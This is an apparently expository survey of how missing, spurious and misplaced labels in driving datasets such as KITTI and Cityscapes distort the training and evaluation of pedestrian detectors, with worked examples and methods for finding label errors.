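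Existing boxes may also make people search less thoroughly. In the Cityscapes training images, annotators could see the original boxes while they looked for missing objects, and they found 7.6 missing objects per 100 original labels. In the validation images, where they started from scratch, they found 12.2 per 100. The two sets come from different cities, so the difference may have other causes. If it reflects how people search, annotators who check auto-labels will be better at removing bad boxes than at adding missing ones. If the detector missed pedestrians in reflective strips, for example, annotators would often leave them out of the finished labels too.

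## What do wrong labels do to the trained network?

If annotators leave out a pedestrian, the network learns from that person as an example of background. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) explains that the standard loss treats every unlabelled part of an image as background. Suppose a detector places a box on an unlabelled pedestrian and gives it a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian. The detector is right, but the box adds 2.3 to the loss, as much as a labelled pedestrian given a probability of 0.1. Training then changes the weights to lower the probability for the unlabelled pedestrian.

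How much missing labels matter depends partly on the detector. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose candidate boxes and then classify them. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) reports that missing labels hardly affect the first stage, because few of the background samples used to train it contain a well-placed object. The second stage trains on the most promising candidates, which include the unlabelled people. One-stage detectors such as YOLO classify all positions directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, consider these detectors less robust to missing labels.

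### Random and systematic omissions

Take a group of pedestrians who look alike to the network, and suppose annotators have left a share $u$ of them unlabelled. If the network gives each of them the probability $p$, the average loss is

$$-(1-u)\log p - u\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, at $p = 1-u$. The confidence that best fits the labels is therefore the labelled share of the group. With $u = 0.1$, the confidence is 0.9, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 still finds everyone in the group. With $u = 0.6$, which is conceivable for distant or half-hidden people, the confidence is 0.4, and the detector misses the whole group.

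A hypothetical training set of 1,000 pedestrians, 120 of them unlabelled, shows how much depends on where the omissions fall.

| | Omissions spread at random | Omissions only among partly hidden people |
|---|---|---|
| 800 in full view, share unlabelled | 12% | 0% |
| Confidence for this group | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 200 partly hidden, share unlabelled | 12% | 60% |
| Confidence for this group | 0.88 | 0.40 |
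| Missed at a cut-off of 0.5 | nobody | all 200 |

Random omissions are harmless here only because a network trained on correct labels would have given every person a confidence of 1. If that network would have given a dim shape a 0.6 probability of being a person, omitting 20% of the person labels at random lowers the probability to 0.48, which is below the detection threshold, so the detector misses that person.

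Missing labels are unlikely to be completely random, whether a person or a tracking program produced the labels, according to *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020). Small and hidden objects are easier to overlook, and a change in the labelling rules can affect a whole category. If 60% of the images were labelled before construction workers counted as pedestrians, and nobody corrects those labels, the network will give construction workers a confidence of about 0.4.

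Auto-labels can pass such a gap from one network to the next. Suppose a detector misses 90% of pedestrians in reflective strips, and the annotators who check its proposals add a third of the people it missed. That leaves 60% unlabelled, so a new detector trained on these labels misses the entire group. If the new detector then proposes labels for the next batch and annotators again add a third, the unlabelled share rises to 67%. The annotators would have to find more than half of the people the detector missed to break the cycle.

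### Boxes in the wrong place

The same distinction applies to misplaced boxes. If the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and labelled positions, the best prediction is the average of the labelled positions. Errors that average to zero therefore cancel out, but the network learns to reproduce a constant error.

Errors in hand-drawn boxes seem to be mostly of the first kind. For *Narrowing the Gap* (2022), annotators redrew boxes on everyday photographs. Their errors were larger for larger objects but mostly centred on zero, and errors at one edge of a box were only weakly related to errors at the other edges.

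The timing errors that Justo Miro and colleagues found in lidar data do not cancel out in this way. A network trained on the Argoverse 2 boxes, which tended to be too far forward, would place a lorry ahead too far away and an oncoming one too close. The size of this effect is unknown, because the team left retraining on corrected boxes to future work. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) proposes shifting box labels by an average error. This could remove an offset common to all boxes, but the timing error varies with each vehicle's speed and the moment the laser hits it.

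Label errors can do harm even if they average zero. *Narrowing the Gap* added such errors to the labels, and both detection methods it tested were affected. One likely reason is that a displaced label can turn a good candidate box into a background example. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector whose second stage treats a candidate as a pedestrian only if its overlap with a label exceeds 0.7. If a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and the label sits 8 pixels too far to the right, a candidate box exactly on the person overlaps the label by only 0.67, so training counts it as background.

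### Distorted confidence

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Missing labels disturb this match. In the example with 10% random omissions, the network gives its pedestrian detections a confidence of 0.9 although all of them are correct.

*ProSelfLC* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers trained on randomly mislabelled images. Early in training, before the networks began to fit the wrong labels, their confidence was much lower than their accuracy, and more label noise lowered their confidence further. Deep networks can also memorise wrong labels, and the formula for $u$ does not account for this. The classifiers were overconfident on training examples with wrong labels and underconfident on those with correct ones, but their miscalibration on the test data was small.

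For a driving system, low confidence can matter even if the cut-off is low. The dim shape in mid-road had a true probability of 0.17 of being a person. If annotators had left half of such people unlabelled, the network would output about 0.08, and a planner that slows down at 0.1 would not react.

Developers can recalibrate a network by adjusting its scores to match its accuracy on a validation set, but the validation labels contain errors too. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a correction for the case where a share $\epsilon$ of labels has a randomly chosen wrong class. With $k$ classes and a true accuracy $A$, the accuracy measured against these labels is

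$$\tilde{A} = (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{k-1}(1-A).$$

With two classes, a true accuracy of 0.95 and 10% wrong labels, the measured accuracy is 0.86. Ordinary recalibration would lower the confidence to 0.86, whereas solving the equation for $A$ recovers 0.95. Developers need only estimate the average label error rate among predictions of similar confidence, which is easier than identifying the wrong labels.

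The correction assumes that errors are random, so applying an average error rate does not fix systematic ones. In the hypothetical training set, 12% of all pedestrians lack a label. Correcting for that rate raises the detector's confidence for the partly hidden group from 0.40 to 0.45 (0.40/0.88), and the detector still misses all 200 of them.

Soft labels address a different source of miscalibration, which is that the dataset assigns a single class with certainty to ambiguous objects. Penquitt and colleagues trained two detectors, RT-DETR and YOLOv8, on soft labels and on the corresponding single-class labels. They report that soft labels improved calibration for RT-DETR, but for YOLOv8 the usual measure of calibration error fell on only two of four datasets. The gains were small, possibly because the loss functions were designed for single-class labels.

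### Retraining on corrected labels

The clearest evidence that wrong labels harm pedestrian detection comes from Li and colleagues. They cleaned the training labels of KAIST, a dataset of paired colour and thermal street images, and retrained the same detector. Both versions were tested on the same images, whose labels another team had already improved. The miss rate, averaged over cut-offs that produce between one false detection per 100 images and one per image, fell from 11.6% to about 7.5%.

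Cleaning the labels removed about a third of the misses. It helped about as much as the team's new network design, which had lowered the miss rate from the previous best of 15.8% to 11.6%. The result comes from a 2018 detector and one dataset, but a change in the test labels cannot explain it.

Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets and DNN-based detection*, compared several ways of correcting labels. They used KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 images from KITTI, and combined cars and vans into one class. They produced three new sets of labels:

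- The strict set included vehicles at least 15 pixels wide and tall with more than 20% of one side visible. Boxes had to fit the visible part to within 3 pixels.
- The full set included every vehicle the annotator could identify.
- The reduced set kept the original boxes but removed those without a vehicle or with a completely hidden one, about 8% of the total. Where several boxes enclosed the same vehicle, only the best remained.

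The team trained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DETR on the original labels and on each new set, then tested the 12 resulting networks on all four versions of the test labels. The table shows average precision (AP), with a required overlap of 50%, on the full set because it comes closest to what was really on the road.

| Training labels | Training boxes | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | DETR |
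|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,302 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Reduced | 4,047 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 60.7 |
| Strict | 4,384 | 82.5 | 75.3 | 66.4 |
| Full | 6,025 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 75.5 |

Chan and colleagues report a gain of up to 9% from better labels, which matches the 9.1 points for YOLOv5. DETR gained more, 10.9 points. The strict labels seem to have made no difference to YOLOv5, but its published results for the strict and original labels are identical on three of the four test versions, so one row may contain a copying error.

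Detectors trained on the full set had an advantage because the same labelling rules applied in training and testing. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since YOLOv5 and DETR also scored higher on the original test labels, though Faster R-CNN scored lower. The full set also had 40% more training boxes, so the gain may come partly from the additional examples and partly from no longer training the detectors to treat unlabelled vehicles as background.

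Removing wrong boxes from the training labels did not help every detector. Chan and colleagues conclude that it benefits Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, but Faster R-CNN improved only on the original and reduced test labels and got slightly worse on the other two versions. DETR got worse on all four. The team suggests that wrong boxes may help DETR generalise, or that it had too few boxes left to learn from. Differences of a few points could also come from the random seed, since the reduced set had only 255 fewer training boxes than the original and the team describes one training run per set of labels.

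In a larger comparison in 2026, Penquitt and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv8 on their new labels. The changes in AP, compared with training on the original labels, differed greatly between the two driving datasets.

| Dataset | Change on the new test labels | Change on the original test labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | +27.5 to +34.1 points | −36.3 to −44.0 points |
| Cityscapes | +0.4 to +1.5 points | −0.5 to +0.7 points |

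The KITTI figures mainly reflect a change in labelling rules. Unlike the original labels, the new ones cover the "don't care" regions. Each detector did well on labels that followed the same rules as its training labels and badly on the others. Penquitt and colleagues point out that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or a different task. On Cityscapes, where the two sets of labels were more alike, correcting the labels made little difference to the average score.

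### How much noise can a network tolerate?

The small effect on Cityscapes fits other evidence that networks can learn well from imperfect labels. *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning Based Segmentation Models* (2023) tested object outlines of varying accuracy on everyday photographs. Better outlines improved the network, but halving their error helped only marginally compared with doubling the number of training images. The experiment assumed that the annotators' errors were unbiased, so its advice for developers on a limited budget applies to careless outlines but much less to a labeling rule that leaves out half-hidden people.

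A little noise can even be useful. Developers sometimes use *label smoothing*, which replaces a target of 1 with a value such as 0.9 to stop the network becoming overconfident. Randomly omitting 10% of labels has a similar effect on the best-fitting confidence, but smoothing applies to all examples alike and does not label any pedestrian as background.

Experiments with deliberately added errors show that this tolerance has limits. In *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022), every type of error significantly reduced the quality of the trained detectors. Randomly changed classes did the most damage, followed by spurious boxes and then missing boxes. That order depends on how many errors of each type the experimenters add, and in KITTI and Cityscapes, wrong classes are much rarer than missing boxes.

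*Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) reports that newer detectors are generally more robust to added errors, especially DETR-type detectors. In the KITTI MoSeg experiment, by contrast, DETR gained the most from better labels. The dataset's small size may explain the difference, because DETR needs a lot of training data and the full set gave it many more boxes.

A large amount of data can compensate for errors in common classes. *PanorAMS* (2022) describes street images with automatically generated labels. Detection scores dropped significantly when the detector trained on these noisy labels instead of clean ones. With the full noisy dataset, the detector still did reasonably well on the two most frequent classes, buildings and trees. Pedestrians in reflective strips are far less common, and more images do not help if these pedestrians remain unlabeled.

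*Pretraining*, in which a network learns from other data before it sees the driving labels, might also reduce the harm. All 12 networks in the KITTI MoSeg experiment started from weights trained on labelled everyday photographs, but the choice of driving labels still affected them. Pretraining on unlabelled video would keep annotators' errors out of the first phase, and could reduce the number of labels a developer needs, leaving more money to check each one. But the detector still has to learn from labels what to report as a pedestrian. If those labels leave out 60% of half-hidden people, the best-fitting confidence for that group remains 0.4, whatever the starting weights. A pretrained network might learn the omission more precisely, because it can better distinguish half-hidden people from those in full view.

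## What do wrong labels do to test results?

A detector that has learned to ignore half-hidden people should do badly on test images that show such people. But if annotators also left them unlabeled in the test set, the scoring software doesn't count them as missed, and the detector can pass.

### People without labels and labels without people

Suppose a share $u$ of the pedestrians in a test set have no label. The detector misses a share $m_L$ of the labelled pedestrians and a share $m_U$ of the unlabelled ones. Its true miss rate is

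$$m = (1-u)\,m_L + u\,m_U,$$

but the software can only calculate $m_L$. If 10% of the pedestrians have no label, and the detector misses 2% of the labelled and 50% of the unlabelled ones, the test reports 2%. The truth is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. The two figures agree only if the detector does equally well on both groups. That is unlikely, because the small and half-hidden people whom annotators overlook are also hard for a detector to find.

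$m_U$ can't be measured without finding the unlabelled people. It could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the true miss rate in this example could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The width of that range is always $u$. A developer who wants to show a miss rate below 0.1% must therefore either know that annotators overlooked fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 or have other evidence about the people they overlooked.

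When labels are missing, the software also counts correct detections as false. Among 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them unlabelled, the detector in the example finds 882 labelled and 50 unlabelled people. All 932 boxes are correct, but the software counts 50 of them as false and reports a precision of 95%. A better detector that found 90 of the unlabelled people would have 90 correct detections counted as false.

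Penquitt and colleagues ran Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, and compared its apparent false detections with their corrected labels for KITTI and Cityscapes. At the confidence cut-off that best picked out label errors, 57% of the apparent false detections in KITTI and 28% in Cityscapes coincided with an error in the original labels. KITTI's scoring would have ignored many of the KITTI boxes because they lie in its "don't care" regions.

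Spurious labels have the opposite effect on the miss rate. If a label marks an empty stretch of pavement, a good detector outputs nothing there, and the software counts a miss. With a share $s$ of such labels, the reported miss rate is

$$r = (1-s)\,m + s.$$

If 1% of pedestrian labels mark places where there is no pedestrian, and the detector truly misses 0.1% of pedestrians, the measured miss rate is about 1.1%. A flawless detector would get 1.0%, so a test with these labels cannot verify a target of 0.1%. Subtracting an estimate of the share of spurious labels, $s$, does not solve the problem, because an audit of 10,000 labels that finds 100 spurious ones has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way, which is twice the target.

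Engineers can, however, check every apparent miss. Among 10,000 labels there would be about 110, and engineers can quickly see which ones mark empty pavement. A pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked would not be on that list, because there is neither a label nor a box to check. Missing labels are therefore a more serious safety problem than labels on empty pavement.

### When labeller and detector miss the same people

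Auto-labels make a missed pedestrian more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a program labels a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, misses 100 of them, and nobody corrects its output. The detector under test also misses 100, not necessarily the same ones, so its true miss rate is 10%. The reported miss rate depends on how many pedestrians both missed.

| People missed by both | Apparent misses among the 900 labelled | Reported miss rate | Apparent false detections |
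|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 90 | 10% | 90 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.2% | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A detector looks better in testing, on both misses and false detections, the more closely its errors match those of the labelling program. Two networks of similar design trained on the same images may well fail on the same people, such as those wearing reflective strips. A larger network may produce better labels, but it does not expose weaknesses that it shares with the detector.

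Penquitt and colleagues also trained a second detector, Cascade R-CNN, on each dataset, and its results give indirect evidence of shared errors. They kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.01 and counted the label errors that had a nearby box disagreeing with the labels. Cascade R-CNN produced such a box for 62% of the errors in KITTI and 79% of those in Cityscapes, while Grounding DINO did so for nearly all of them. Part of this difference is due to chance, because Grounding DINO produced so many boxes and an overlap of only 0.1 was enough to count. Fewer than 2% of its boxes that disagreed with the labels pointed to a real error.

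Object size matters here too. For clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall, Cascade R-CNN produced a box for 95% of the label errors in KITTI and 87% in Cityscapes. These shares include boxes with a confidence near 0.01, most of which a driving system would discard. At the confidence cut-off that best identified label errors, the shares were only 27% in KITTI and 31% in Cityscapes.

An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Checks that compared the labels with the output of trained detectors missed up to 66% of these errors.

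A detector can also share a constant offset with the labels. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) found such an offset in the Caltech dataset of street videos from Los Angeles. Annotators had drawn boxes in some frames, and software had filled in the boxes for the frames between them along straight lines. People bob up and down as they walk, so most of the filled-in boxes were slightly off. The team redrew the labels and measured the median overlap between the boxes of correctly detected pedestrians and both the original and the redrawn test labels.

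| Training labels | Overlap with original test labels | Overlap with corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original Caltech | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Corrected Caltech | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| INRIA, a different dataset (and a different detector) | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The detector trained on the original labels had apparently learned their offset. Its boxes seemed the most accurate of the three when tested against the original labels but were the least accurate against the corrected ones. The offset also affected people's scores. Zhang and colleagues had experts mark the pedestrians by hand, and the experts clearly outperformed the detectors in every comparison except the one that required an overlap of 0.8.

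### KITTI and Cityscapes scored again

Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on the original and the new labels of KITTI and Cityscapes. The new labels include only objects whose class had a probability of at least 0.8. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN were trained on the original labels of each dataset. Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT, which work from text prompts, were used without this training. The table shows average precision (AP), averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

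| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

Much of RT-DETR's 51-point drop on KITTI comes from a change in the rules, so the drop does not mean that the model finds only a third as many road users as its developers thought.

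In the validation images, 2,527 clearly recognisable objects had no original label, and 1,863 of them (74%) were in the "don't care" regions, which only the new labels cover. A detector that has learned to ignore distant areas will miss many of these objects.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit for this effect. It uses the larger set of new labels, which includes every object with a class probability above one half, because Penquitt and colleagues give per-class object counts for that set. RT-DETR scored 78.5 on the original labels and 23.4 on this set, a drop of 55 points. Averaged over the seven classes, there are 60 original labels for every 100 new ones. If RT-DETR still found every object it had found before but none of the additional ones, its score would fall to about 47. The additional objects, whether in excluded regions or elsewhere, can therefore account for at most about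 31 of the 55 points, and the remaining 24 or more must have other causes.

Different rules for drawing boxes are probably the main reason RT-DETR scored lower with the new labels. With a required overlap of 50%, its score fell from 96.2 to 50.2, or by about half. At 75%, it fell from 87.8 to 26.8, or by more than two thirds. Additional objects alone would have reduced both scores by about the same proportion, so many of RT-DETR's boxes must be close to the new ones without fitting them well. Its score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4, although only 188 clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall lacked a label in the validation images.

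Another group's corrections support this explanation. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a manual check of 97 KITTI images with 566 boxes. The reviewers kept 525 boxes but adjusted 494 to fit the visible part of the object better. If KITTI's boxes often include hidden parts, a detector trained on them will draw boxes larger than the corrected ones. Grounding DINO had not learned KITTI's labeling conventions, and its score at a required overlap of 75% rose from 29.5 on the old labels to 44.8 on the new ones.

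Class definitions affect the results more by changing which objects count than by moving objects between classes. In the validation images, only 141 clearly recognisable objects had a different class in the original labels, but the number of people labelled as sitting rose from 40 to 229. If RT-DETR found only the original 40, its score for this class might fall from 78 to 14. Because AP gives each of the seven classes equal weight, that would lower the overall score by 9 points, although sitting people make up less than 2% of the objects. These 9 points are part of the 31 already attributed to additional objects.

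Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors overfit to the original labels and do not generalise well to the actual task. That criticism is fair if the task is to find every visible road user, but the detectors had learned a different task. Retraining RT-DETR on the new labels raised its score on them by 34 points. Its original score of 78.5 measures how well it reproduces KITTI's labels, including their omissions. Neither that score nor 27.3 can be converted into a miss rate for people on the road.

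On Cityscapes, where the two sets of labels are more alike, all six scores rose by 2.2 to 9.6 points. Some boxes that had counted as false detections now matched a label, but much of the rise came from leaving out ambiguous objects. When the new labels included every object with a class probability above 0.5, RT-DETR gained only 0.9 points. Raising the threshold to 0.8 added another 3.4 points.

Leaving ambiguous objects out of a safety test removes people the detector is likely to miss, although leaving them out makes sense when the purpose is to find clear errors in the labels. If eight of eleven annotators recognise a dim shape as a pedestrian, its probability of being one is put at 0.73, so it counts as ambiguous and is left out of the test.

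### What a stable ranking is worth

Penquitt and colleagues report that the ranking of the detectors remained largely stable. On the two datasets of everyday photographs, only adjacent detectors swapped places. The ranking changed more on the driving datasets. Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes, where RT-DETR fell from first to third. On KITTI, RT-DETR's lead over Faster R-CNN shrank from 13.2 points to 0.6.

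Spurious labels add about the same number of apparent misses to every detector's result, so they rarely change how the detectors rank. This helps a developer choosing between designs trained on the same labels.

Missing labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The detector in the first example missed 2% of the labelled people and 50% of the unlabelled ones, for a true miss rate of 6.8%. Another detector that misses 3% of the labelled people and 20% of the unlabelled ones has a true miss rate of 4.7%, but it ranks lower because the test counts only labelled people.

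Even a correct ranking of detectors cannot show that the best one is good enough. A manufacturer needs an absolute figure to compare with its validation target, and correcting the labels changes that figure the most.

### Narrow leads and displaced boxes

Researchers often present a new detector as an advance because it beats the previous best by a small margin. Displaced labels can change scores by more than that margin. If the label for a 4.5-metre-long car is placed 0.9 metres too far forward, a test that requires an overlap of 0.7 counts a perfectly placed box as a miss, while a detector that reproduces the displacement receives the maximum score.

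Justo Miro and colleagues tested how sensitive a benchmark is to such errors. They used VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector with publicly available weights, and the validation labels of Argoverse 2. They treated these labels as correct and displaced the boxes at random, by amounts that matched the errors they had estimated in ten sequences. The standard deviation was about 0.45 metres along the direction of travel and 0.18 metres across it. The composite score in the table also rewards accurate boxes.

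| Detector and labels | AP | Composite score | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNeXt, original labels | 30.5 | 23.0 | 0.461 m |
| FSD (the previous best), original labels | 28.2 | 22.7 | not given |
| VoxelNeXt, displaced labels | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.650 m |

VoxelNeXt had outscored FSD by 2.3 points of AP and 0.3 points of the composite score. Displacing the labels lowered VoxelNeXt's AP by 4.5 points and its composite score by 4.3, although the detector had not changed.

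This does not prove that VoxelNeXt's lead was false. Justo Miro and colleagues did not retest FSD, which would probably have lost points too. They based the displacements on the fastest traffic in the dataset, so the effect may be exaggerated. Real timing errors are also not random, so VoxelNeXt may have learned some of the displacement from its training labels and gained points as a result. The experiment cannot show how VoxelNeXt's score would change on correct labels, but a lead of 0.3 points is too small to rely on until someone has tested this.

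*Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reports a miss rate on Caltech of 6.45% with the original test labels and 4.36% with the newer ones. Its detector beat the previous best on both sets, by 0.91 and 0.64 percentage points respectively. Changing the labels made more than twice as much difference as the new method, and errors in the original labels had made the detector look worse than it was.

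### From a wrong score to a release

A car maker has to choose between two pedestrian detectors for its emergency braking system. The test set contains 10,000 pedestrians at night, 300 of them wearing reflective strips. A labelling program proposed the bounding boxes and missed 270 of the 300. Annotators checked its proposals and added 90 of the missed pedestrians, leaving 180 unlabelled. All the other labels are correct.

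Detector C is a smaller version of the labelling program and misses the same 270 people in reflective strips as the program does. Detector D learned from additional images of such people and misses only 60 of them. It misses the same proportion of those with labels as of those without. C does slightly better on everyone else, missing 2.0% compared with 2.2% for D. Each detector produces 60 boxes where nobody is standing.

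The car maker will release a detector only if it misses fewer than 3% of pedestrians and produces no more than 150 false detections in the test.

| | C, reported | C, true | D, reported | D, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 284 of 9,820 (2.9%) | 464 of 10,000 (4.6%) | 237 of 9,820 (2.4%) | 273 of 10,000 (2.7%) |
| False detections | 60 | 60 | 204 | 60 |
| Meets both criteria | yes | no | no | yes |

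The car maker rejects D because D found 144 unlabelled people and the software counted each one as a false detection. It releases C, which misses nine out of ten people wearing reflective strips. On the road, the strips stay in the headlights as the car approaches, so C is likely to miss the same person in one image after another. The tracker then has no earlier box to fill in for the missed detections, and the car does not brake.

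An engineer who looked through D's 204 apparent false detections would see 144 pedestrians and realise that the labels were incomplete. C's 284 apparent misses include 90 people in reflective strips, which is a weaker clue, though somebody who looked at all the images might notice the pattern. The other 180 people whom C missed appear in neither list.

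## How can label errors be found and prevented?

In the example of detectors C and D, 180 of the pedestrians were missing from both the labels and C's boxes, so comparing the two would not reveal them. Finding missing labels therefore requires another source of information, such as a different network, a second sensor or a person looking at the image. Software can check every image with little human effort, but people have to confirm what it flags.

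### How software picks out suspect labels

The simplest method is to run a detector over the labelled images and collect every predicted box that matches no label. A reviewer then checks these boxes in order of confidence, starting with the highest. If the detector gives a box a 0.95 probability of being a pedestrian and there is no label nearby, either the detector is wrong or the annotators missed a person. This also catches misplaced labels, because a label that is too far off doesn't match the detector's box.

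*Loss inspection* examines the training loss for each object instead of averaging it, and a reviewer checks the objects with the largest losses. An unlabelled pedestrian whom the network recognises produces a high loss, while empty road produces almost no loss. The loss also covers class and position, so a van labelled as a car can stand out too.

Two further methods refine the comparison between detections and labels. *MetaDetect* trains a second classifier to estimate whether a detection is correct, then flags detections that seem correct but match no label. *ObjectLab* calculates separate scores for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes.

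Because driving data are videos, Kang and colleagues' program Fixy can link overlapping boxes from frame to frame into a *track*. It learns from existing labels how common each size and speed is for each class. To find unlabeled road users, it discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the remaining tracks, which contain only a lidar network's predictions, by plausibility.

Suppose the network predicts a truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 m/s. If the learned likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is

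$$\frac{\ln 0.37+\ln 0.39+\ln 0.21}{3} = -1.17.$$

Fixy gives a lower score to phantom objects that change size or jump about, so real objects tend to rank higher. In the one scene that Kang and colleagues had searched exhaustively, 18 of the 24 missing road users were among the ten highest-ranked candidates for their class. Fixy also found the briefly visible motorcycle that the developer's auditors had overlooked. In the Lyft data, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 39% for a hand-written consistency rule combined with ranking by confidence. The difference was smaller on the company's own data, at 76% to 71%, and that result comes from a single scene.

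In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find label errors. They treated the object outlines in Cityscapes as correct, then introduced errors for about one object in five by deleting the object, changing its class or adding a nonexistent one. The network learned to mark these errors using the camera image, the altered labels, another network's prediction and a map of where the labels and prediction differed.

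### Simulated errors and real ones

This network found 2,975 of 3,106 simulated errors in new images (95.8%), and 40.2% of the places it flagged were errors. It found 323 of 459 genuine errors in Cityscapes (70.4%), but 6.6% of the places it flagged there were errors, so a reviewer would have to look at about 15 places to find one.

The network raised about as many false alarms in the simulation (4,423) as on the original labels (4,568). The share of flagged places that were label errors fell mainly because the original labels contained far fewer errors. Even if the network had found 95.8% of them, only 8.8% of the flagged places would have been errors. Any such method will look more efficient in a simulation where one object in five has a label error than it will be on a carefully labelled dataset.

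The 70.4% is probably too high as well. The team compiled its list of genuine errors by reviewing the proposals of this network and one older method, so the list omits any error that neither proposed.

The 2026 benchmark by Penquitt and colleagues avoids this problem because its list of errors comes from people who relabelled the images. It compares methods by their F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of flagged boxes that are real errors and $R$ is the share of errors found. The table shows each method at the cut-off that gave its best F1.

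| Method | KITTI: flagged boxes that are errors | KITTI: errors found | KITTI: F1 | Cityscapes: flagged boxes that are errors | Cityscapes: errors found | Cityscapes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by confidence | 57% | 62% | 59.3% | 28% | 44% | 34.2% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 36.9% | 24% | 39% | 29.7% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 24.3% | 24% | 34% | 28.1% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 22.9% | 19% | 41% | 26.0% |

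Simple ranking by confidence performed best on both datasets and on two sets of everyday photographs, although the specialised methods had done well in earlier tests with simulated errors. ObjectLab and MetaDetect used the same Grounding DINO boxes as the simple ranking, so their extra calculations seem to have made the ranking worse.

The comparison with loss inspection is less fair. That method needs a two-stage detector, so it ran on Cascade R-CNN trained on each dataset's labels. But loss inspection also scored lower on simulated errors in the test by Penquitt and colleagues, where its F1 on everyday photographs from COCO was 26%, compared with 51% for ranking by confidence. The 2026 benchmark did not include Fixy or the network trained on simulated errors, so their rank is unknown.

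The simple ranking is a good starting point for developers. But even at its best cut-off, it misses 38% of the label errors in KITTI and 56% of those in Cityscapes, and a lower cut-off quickly fills the list with false alarms.

### Blind spots in the checking network

All of these methods depend on a network's predictions. If a detector gives an unlabelled person in reflective strips a pedestrian probability of 0.02, its output matches the missing label, so the loss is only 0.02 and the box appears near the bottom of any ranking or not at all. Fixy has no track to score if the lidar network predicts nothing.

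The network trained on simulated errors has the same weakness. In one experiment it performed slightly better without the camera image, using only the labels, the other network's prediction and the differences between them. It seems to work largely by comparing labels with predictions, which helps little when the same person is missing from both.

Developers can reduce the overlap between label errors and the errors of the detector that checks them by not using a detector on images it trained on, since it may have memorised the wrong labels. It also helps to use a detector with different training data, as Grounding DINO had in the benchmark, or a different sensor. Reflective strips that break up a person's outline for a camera may have less effect on a network that uses lidar distances, but someone almost hidden behind a parked car is hard to detect with any sensor. Fixy's learned rules could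 create a different blind spot, since a person carrying a ladder has an unusual volume and may get a low score.

### Correcting KITTI's pedestrian labels

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt et al., 2025) tested both finding and correcting label errors on 1,497 KITTI images. The detectors YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN supplied candidate boxes, and the error-finding methods ranked them. Crowd workers then judged whether a box contained a real human and what that person was doing. Eleven people answered each question, and eleven more answered it if the first group disagreed. Multiplying the share of "human" answers by the share of "standing or walking" answers gives the probability that the box contains a pedestrian.

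To find out how many errors the process missed, the team also had people label the images from scratch in two different ways, then merged the results. Drawing took about 104 seconds per box and the questions about 125, or roughly 195 hours for 3,078 boxes, not counting the time spent removing duplicates.

The new labels revealed 330 pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall whose original labels were missing or badly placed. Most of the automated approaches found 150 to 200 of them with no more effort than the least laborious way of labelling from scratch. But YOLOX's boxes covered only 186 of the 330, and Cascade R-CNN's covered 260. Reviewers could not find the rest because they never saw a box for those people. Among the specialised methods, only MetaDetect with YOLOX consistently did better than the plain detector, which fits the later benchmark.

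Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality reviews introduce more errors than they remove. Replacing the two questions with "Is the object a pedestrian?" cut the time per box from 57 to 38 seconds but introduced several hundred new errors.

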